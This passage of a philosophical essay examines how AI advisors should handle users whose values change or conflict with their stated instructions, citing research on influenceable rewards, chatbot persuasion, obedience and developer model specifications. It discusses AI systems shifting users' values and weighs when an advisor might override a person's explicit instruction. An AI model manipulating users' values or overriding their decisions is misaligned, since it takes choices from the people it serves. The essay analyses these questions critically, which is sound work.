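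Suppose the advisor tells Mara that, judging by her conduct, she probably cares most about her values. She likes this description and starts spending even more time on her causes. If she would have responded this way under either hypothesis, her new conduct is not evidence for either, and the probability should stay at two thirds. But if the advisor ignores its own influence and uses 0.3 and 0.6 again, it raises the probability to four fifths, treating the effect of its advice as evidence that the advice was right.

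Models of AI systems that make a series of decisions usually have one fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) presents a formal model with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ stands for the values a person has at a given time. The system's actions can change θ, so the same event can get different scores before and after the change.

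Suppose an advisor can either leave Mara alone for ten years or persuade her to become M1. As before, staying as she is scores 6 a year, and M1's life scores 2 a year by Mara's present values and 9 by M1's. If the advisor persuades her, her values change after the first year.

| Values used to score each year | Leaving her alone | Persuading her |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at the start | 60 | 20 |
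| Those she has that year | 60 | 83 |
| Those she has at the end | 60 | 90 |

A system that used either of the last two rules would have a reason to persuade Mara, whatever she thinks of M1 now. The first rule protects her, but it could give an advisor a reason to talk Nora out of joining a debating club, if a brave life scored badly by Nora's timid values. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the system's aim and found that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. For example, an advisor that spoke only when every possible later Mara would approve could give almost no advice.

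Some evidence suggests that conversations with AI systems can change people's values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed some of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and others with a neutral one. The first chatbot made judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later the effects were larger, at 1.0 to 2.1. The neutral chatbot had no effect, and participants didn't notice that the other was trying to persuade them. These effects are very large and come from a small sample, so they need replication. Most AI advisors also aren't instructed to change anyone's morals.

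But an advisor may influence people even without such instructions. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews experiments in which people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later said they had followed its advice about health, careers and relationships. In another experiment, flattering advice made people less willing to act for the benefit of others.

One proposed use of personalised patient predictors is to draft an advance directive while the person is still competent to correct it. Mara could use an advisor in the same way to draft a new statement about survival. She could catch its mistakes, but a fluent draft might persuade her that it was right, so she should write down her own answer before reading it. If conativists are correct, a draft that changed what she cared about would also change which successors she could survive as.

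## What should an AI advisor do when stated criteria and inferred values conflict?

Even an advisor that was good at inferring Mara's values would have to decide what to do if she rejected the inference. It could rely on its model of her or on what she said, and either could be wrong.

### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) discusses this problem for personalised advisors, which try to help people live better by their own standards rather than by a moral theory that developers have built in. Lang imagines a system with two models of its user, one of the person she is now and one of the person she hopes to become. When she asks for advice, the system recommends whatever seems likely to narrow the gap between the two.

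Suppose the user is a lapsed vegetarian who has told the advisor that she wants to give up meat for good. The family she is staying with offers her a meat dish, and she asks whether to eat it. The advisor reminds her of her aim, and she replies that this isn't who she is or who she wants to be. Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. The advisor can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with, though it may then hold her to ideals she has outgrown. Or it can "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she now professes, at the risk of helping her make excuses.

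Lang gives three possible explanations for a user's denial that she holds a value her advisor has inferred. The advisor's model of her may be wrong, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value and deny it out of weakness of will or ignorance of herself. An honest user who knows herself well can distinguish the first two by saying whether she never held the value or no longer holds it. Weakness of will is harder to detect because a weak-willed user may say the same things. In an example Lang takes from Giubilini and Savulescu, a utilitarian finds his advisor's recommendations so demanding that he gives up utilitarianism. He may have discovered what he really believes, or he may be rationalizing his wish to keep his money.

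Lang explains weakness of will using Callard's view that a person can have two conflicting outlooks at once. The vegetarian's considered outlook gives no weight to the taste of meat, but another outlook, which she doesn't endorse, still moves her at dinner. Lang thinks the advisor should support her considered outlook by default but let her challenge it. Being able to challenge it matters because a considered outlook can be the worse one. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while sincerely believing that this is wrong, and an advisor that always supported Huck's considered outlook would have told him to turn Jim in.

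### Giving reasons for a change

Lang's remedy is "co-reasoning", a continuing conversation in which the advisor and the user must both give reasons. The advisor can find patterns in years of records, while the user can look into her own mind and knows about parts of her life that the advisor can't observe. She doesn't have to prove that her new values are good, only that she now holds them. The burden of proof is heavier if the change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. If she feels that she has betrayed herself, this suggests weakness of will, whereas a feeling of distance from the old ideal suggests a real change. If the conversation settles nothing, the advisor leaves its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

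This is sensible advice for the vegetarian, but if the burden of proof depends on how abrupt a change is, the advisor can miss slow changes. Each of Gandhi's pills makes only a small difference and comes with an obvious motive, so a co-reasoning advisor might accept all hundred revisions. To avoid this, it would also have to compare each new Gandhi with the first one. M1's change, by contrast, is abrupt and enormous, but she could prove it with the surgeon's invoice. The invoice would show that her values are new, but not whether an advisor that Mara engaged should now work for M1.

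The three explanations also apply to the mismatch between Mara's sentence and her conduct. The advisor may have misread her conduct, she may have changed since she wrote the sentence, or she may have misdescribed what she cares about. The advisor could start by asking whether she wrote the sentence before or after her father fell ill.

Any such advisor needs a rule for deciding which revisions to accept, and Lang argues in a footnote that users can't freely personalise this rule. Suppose Mara's advisor accepts a change of values only if she explains it and repeats it a week later. She then asks it to immediately accept whatever she says. If the advisor uses the old rule to approve her request, it gives up the rule that justified the approval, which Lang considers self-defeating.

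It isn't obviously a paradox, though. Parliaments use their existing voting rules to adopt new ones, and nobody thinks this makes the new rules invalid. The argument does show that some rule must be in force at any time, and that somebody must have supplied the first one. There is also a practical danger, because a user who relaxed the rule in a weak moment would face no scrutiny afterwards.

### Four policies for Mara

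Suppose Mara has a progressive illness and can only become M1 or M2. She has asked an AI advisor to arrange the treatment she would survive. Her stated criterion about memory rules out M2, but the advisor has inferred that she cares most about her values, which only M2 would keep.

| Policy | Best case | Worst failure |
|---|---|---|
| Obey her stated criterion | She meant it, and the advisor keeps her from becoming someone she would not regard as herself | She wrote it carelessly and loses the values she cared about most |
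| Act on her inferred values | She misdescribed herself, and the advisor saves what she cares about | The inference is wrong, and the advisor ends her existence by her own criterion, against her instructions |
| Show her the discrepancy and let her decide | She corrects either her sentence or the advisor | The advisor's way of presenting the evidence produces her answer |
| Delay and favour reversible steps | Better evidence arrives while both treatments are still available | She loses her competence, or both treatments, while the advisor waits |

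Obedience lets Mara predict what the advisor will do. But she specified only who wouldn't be her, so an advisor that sent her to become M1 would go beyond what she wrote.

The case for acting on inferred values is strongest when a patient can't answer and has left no instructions, as with the patient preference predictors. Mara can answer, so it would be hard to justify not asking her. Lang quotes the philosopher Matthieu Queloz's objection that a personalised model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Even a correct prediction would take the decision away from Mara. Lang agrees that an AI system can't relieve people of such decisions, but thinks co-reasoning leaves the decision with the user.

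Showing Mara the discrepancy respects her authority, but people tend to trust machines too much, and Lang warns that they may do so even about their own values. A user who accepts a false description of herself may then change to fit it. He suggests that advisors, by default, use plain text and report facts in the least biasing way they can. The advisor could remind Mara that she said her father was entirely himself after he had forgotten her childhood, and ask what she makes of this, without telling her what she really values.

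Delay is attractive if it does little harm, but a step is reversible only if someone is willing to reverse it later. If Mara tried being M1 for a month, M1 might refuse to change back. Mara could instruct the clinic in advance to ignore the refusal, but M1 would be competent, and the clinic would have to treat her by force.

The advisor can combine these policies by showing Mara the evidence, giving her as much time as her illness allows, and then doing what she decides. It has to choose between her stated criterion and its own inference about her values only if she becomes unable to answer before she decides.

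### How sure must the advisor be?

Suppose this has happened, and the advisor must either defer to the sentence or override it. Let *p* be the probability that its inference is right. Count a wrong deferral as a loss of 1 and a wrong override as a loss of *k*. The expected loss from deferring is then *p*, and the expected loss from overriding is *k*(1 − *p*). Overriding is better only if

*p* > *k* ÷ (*k* + 1).

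If wrongly overriding Mara's sentence is three times as bad as wrongly deferring to it, the advisor should override only when it is more than 75 per cent confident that the sentence misdescribes what she cares about. Its estimate from her conduct was two thirds. At that level, overriding has an expected loss of 3 × 1/3 = 1 and deferring has an expected loss of 1 × 2/3 = 0.67, so the advisor should follow the sentence even though it thinks the sentence is probably inaccurate.

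| Cost of a wrong override, compared with a wrong deferral | Confidence needed to override | Is two thirds enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | yes |
| Twice as much | 67% | the options are equal |
| Three times as much | 75% | no |
| Nine times as much | 90% | no |

The estimate itself also rested on guesses about her habits and left out the sentence as evidence.

The calculation also shows why the advisor should have asked Mara while it could. Suppose that a careful conversation would get the right answer from her nine times in ten, whether she cares most about her values or her memory, and that the advisor would follow her answer. One time in 15, she would care most about her values but say memory, for a loss of 1. One time in 30, she would care most about memory but say values, for a loss of 3. The total expected loss is 1/15 + 3/30, or about 0.17, compared with at least 0.67 without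 the conversation. The conversation is therefore worth having unless it is more than half as bad as a wrong deferral.

More data about Mara can improve *p*, but it can't by itself determine *k*. If she cares most about memory, becoming M2 is a disaster for her, and if she cares most about her values, becoming M1 may be just as bad. If we consider only which successor she ends up with, the two mistakes seem about equally bad, which would make *k* equal to 1. Someone might argue for a higher *k* because overruling a person wrongs her, as White's symbolic reason suggests, or because society should be wary of machines that overrule people. Others think that a competent person's instruction is decisive, so no level of confidence would justify overruling it. A developer who sets *k* at 3 is taking a side in these moral and political disagreements.

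Mara could choose the figure herself, which would at least make the value judgement hers. But the advisor would then depend on a number she has probably never thought about, and her answer could be as unreliable as her sentence.

### What the obedience results showed

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a simpler version of this problem, in which a person gives orders to a robot. Her reward from an option *a* is θ·φ(*a*), where φ(*a*) lists the option's features and θ lists how much she cares about each one. She knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from her orders. She is noisily rational, so the probability that she orders *a* is proportional to exp(θ·φ(*a*)/β). She almost always orders the best option when β is close to zero, and orders nearly at random when β is very large.

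Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that makes the best use of a person's orders as evidence of what she wants will, on average, serve her at least as well as one that always obeys. It will serve her better unless she is perfectly rational. For example, if someone nearly always orders coffee but once asks for tea by mistake, the robot can bring coffee. The robot has this advantage only if it sometimes disobeys, and as it learns more, it follows only the orders that are best for her. The advantage is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, but it grows more slowly because their orders are worse evidence.

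These results assume that the robot's model is right. In simulations with ten options and ten features, Milli and colleagues also tested robots whose models included too many or too few features. Extra features did little harm. They made the robot more obedient at first, and it still learned what the person wanted. A robot with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

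Suppose an advisor's model of Mara includes only years of life and progress for her causes, and assumes that she wants more of both. If M2 would do better on both, no weights could explain why Mara refuses to become M2. The advisor would treat her refusal as a mistake and overrule it, however often she repeated it, because its model has no feature for whether the successor would be her.

Milli and colleagues proposed a way to check whether a robot's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period, such as ten orders, then tests whether its best-fitting estimate of her preferences would have led it to do what she first ordered. The estimate should nearly always pass this test. If it fails, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should keep obeying. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow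 orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

That is still good advice, but the proofs cover much less than Mara's case. The model attaches no penalty to disobedience itself, which amounts to setting *k* at 1. The robot learns from many separate orders, whereas Mara will make this choice once. The model also assumes that the person knows her own θ and that θ never changes. Later work has questioned these last two assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observing behavior alone isn't enough to separate a person's values from her mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues modeled systems whose actions can change the values people use to judge them.

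Other critics doubt that preferences are the right thing to infer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values, arguing that they leave out much of what those values mean. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, similarly questions whether a machine that fits people's preferences must also fit their values. Mara may prefer keeping her memories to keeping her patience because she enjoys them, because she feels loyal to the dead people in them, or because she thinks she would no longer exist without them. Her ranking would be the same in each case, but an advisor would need to know the reason, because a good substitute might be enough if she only enjoys her memories.

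### Preferences about who to be

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way for a system to take such concerns into account. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI would do most of the work of inferring preferences, but people would have to build in the right assumptions and the method for combining the results. The system starts with simple comparisons a person makes mentally, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor. It weights each one, groups similar ones, and combines them into a utility function for that person at about that time.

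Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity separately from preferences about the world. Wanting to understand black holes yourself is different from wanting somebody to understand them. Likewise, Mara may want her causes to succeed and also want to be the person who remembers starting them. Armstrong thinks identity preferences may be more fragile than preferences about the world, so adding the two together could be a mistake. He suggests that a system might instead combine them with a function whose result stays close to the lowest score.

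Suppose M2 scores 10 for the success of Mara's causes and 1 for her wish to remain herself, while M1 scores 4 and 6 respectively.

| Successor | Causes | Remaining herself | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| M2 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

Adding the scores favours M2, because success for her causes makes up for the loss of the person who wanted it. Going by the lowest score favours M1. Armstrong thinks the person's own willingness to trade one preference for another should ultimately decide how to combine them, but the system would also have to find out which trades the person would accept.

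The proposal would let the advisor include Mara's sentence in its model instead of treating it as noise. Higher-order preferences can also change the weights. If she wished she cared less about her past, the system would give her attachment to it less weight. But Armstrong would generally reduce the weight of preferences about extreme situations, because people's ordinary concepts may break down in them. Losing most of one's memories is such a situation, so the system might discount Mara's sentence just when she needed it. The method also treats remaining herself as one of her preferences. A conativist could accept this, since conativists think such concerns help determine what a person survives, but an animalist such as Olson would say that Mara's wishes have no bearing on whether M2 is her.

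### What developers tell their systems to do

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values and conduct the company wants its Claude models to have, tells Claude to respect people's right to decide about "things within their own life and purview". Claude may voice concerns about a request but should still respect the user's wishes. It should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. It should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

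OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for users' freedom among its purposes. In a post about an earlier edition, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that no idea is off limits to discuss unless the model would cause significant harm to the user or others.

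For Mara, both companies' rules favour showing her the discrepancy and letting her decide. Neither gives an advisor much freedom to act on her inferred values while she can speak for herself. Anthropic's rules put more emphasis on the user's later good, and they include a test of reflective endorsement: Claude may let people rely on it in ways that they "would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This test is a weaker version of the ideal advisor theories, since it appeals to what a person would think after considering the matter rather than to what she says now.

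The test works well for the programmer, because she would probably give the same answer before and after getting the code. But if Mara relied on Claude to help her become M1, Mara might reject that reliance on reflection and M1 might endorse it, and the test doesn't settle whose reflection counts. The rule about autonomy also leaves open whether M1's future falls within Mara's "own life and purview", which is roughly what Wilkinson and his critics disagree about. A duty to consider a user's long-term flourishing doesn't settle whether M1's happiness would be Mara's.

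OpenAI's principle that users should make their own best decisions leaves the same question open, since it doesn't cover cases where an earlier decision was meant to bind a later self. The company updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, but the changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other things, such as relationships with teenage users and handling false premises. The guidance on false premises could help someone who refuses an anaesthetic because she thinks nobody survives unconsciousness, but not Mara, whose sentence may not rest on any false belief.

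These gaps are understandable, because most users want help with tasks such as code and essays, and nobody can yet buy the operation that would produce M1. But an ordinary user may ask an advisor to hold her to a resolution and later tell it to stop.

### Who sets the default?

If the published rules don't settle such a case, the system's response will depend largely on how its developer trained it. Other companies can also influence the response. Anthropic lets operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, change or restrict its default behaviour within limits, and users can adjust it further if the operator allows. OpenAI similarly ranks its own instructions first, then those of developers who use its models, then those of users.

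Suppose a clinic that sells uploads runs the advisor Mara consults. The clinic would profit if the advisor took psychological continuity for granted and described M3 as a way for her to survive. The advisor could do this without lying, because many philosophers accept a psychological criterion, but it would be omitting that the procedure would kill her on a brute-physical view. A default that favoured bodily continuity would be just as partial, and could lead a dying person to refuse her only chance of surviving. The fairest default is probably to explain the main criteria and ask the person which considerations matter to her, although any such list will leave some criteria out.

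Lang expects people to adopt personalised advisors voluntarily, and thinks having many different ones would reduce the risk of a central authority steering everyone's values. This holds for the values the advisors learn from their users, but less so for the rule for accepting revisions, which Lang says users can't freely personalise. If a few companies supplied most of the advisors, millions of people with very different values could be subject to the same few rules about when they had really changed their minds.

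Governments also make rules about whose instructions count, as the Dutch did for self-binding directives, but citizens can read and debate those laws and vote for people who promise to repeal them. A company can change an AI advisor's defaults with its next model. It helps if companies publish their rules, and a law could require advisors that deal with irreversible medical choices to disclose how they handle conflicting instructions and to let an independent person review any decision to override a patient.

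Users could also choose some of the settings in advance. While she is well, Mara could tell her advisor to override her sentence only if it is at least 95 per cent confident and her sister agrees. If she later asked it to lower the threshold to 60 per cent, the advisor would have to decide whether to accept the change. Unless she had also specified how to handle such requests, it would follow the developer's rule.
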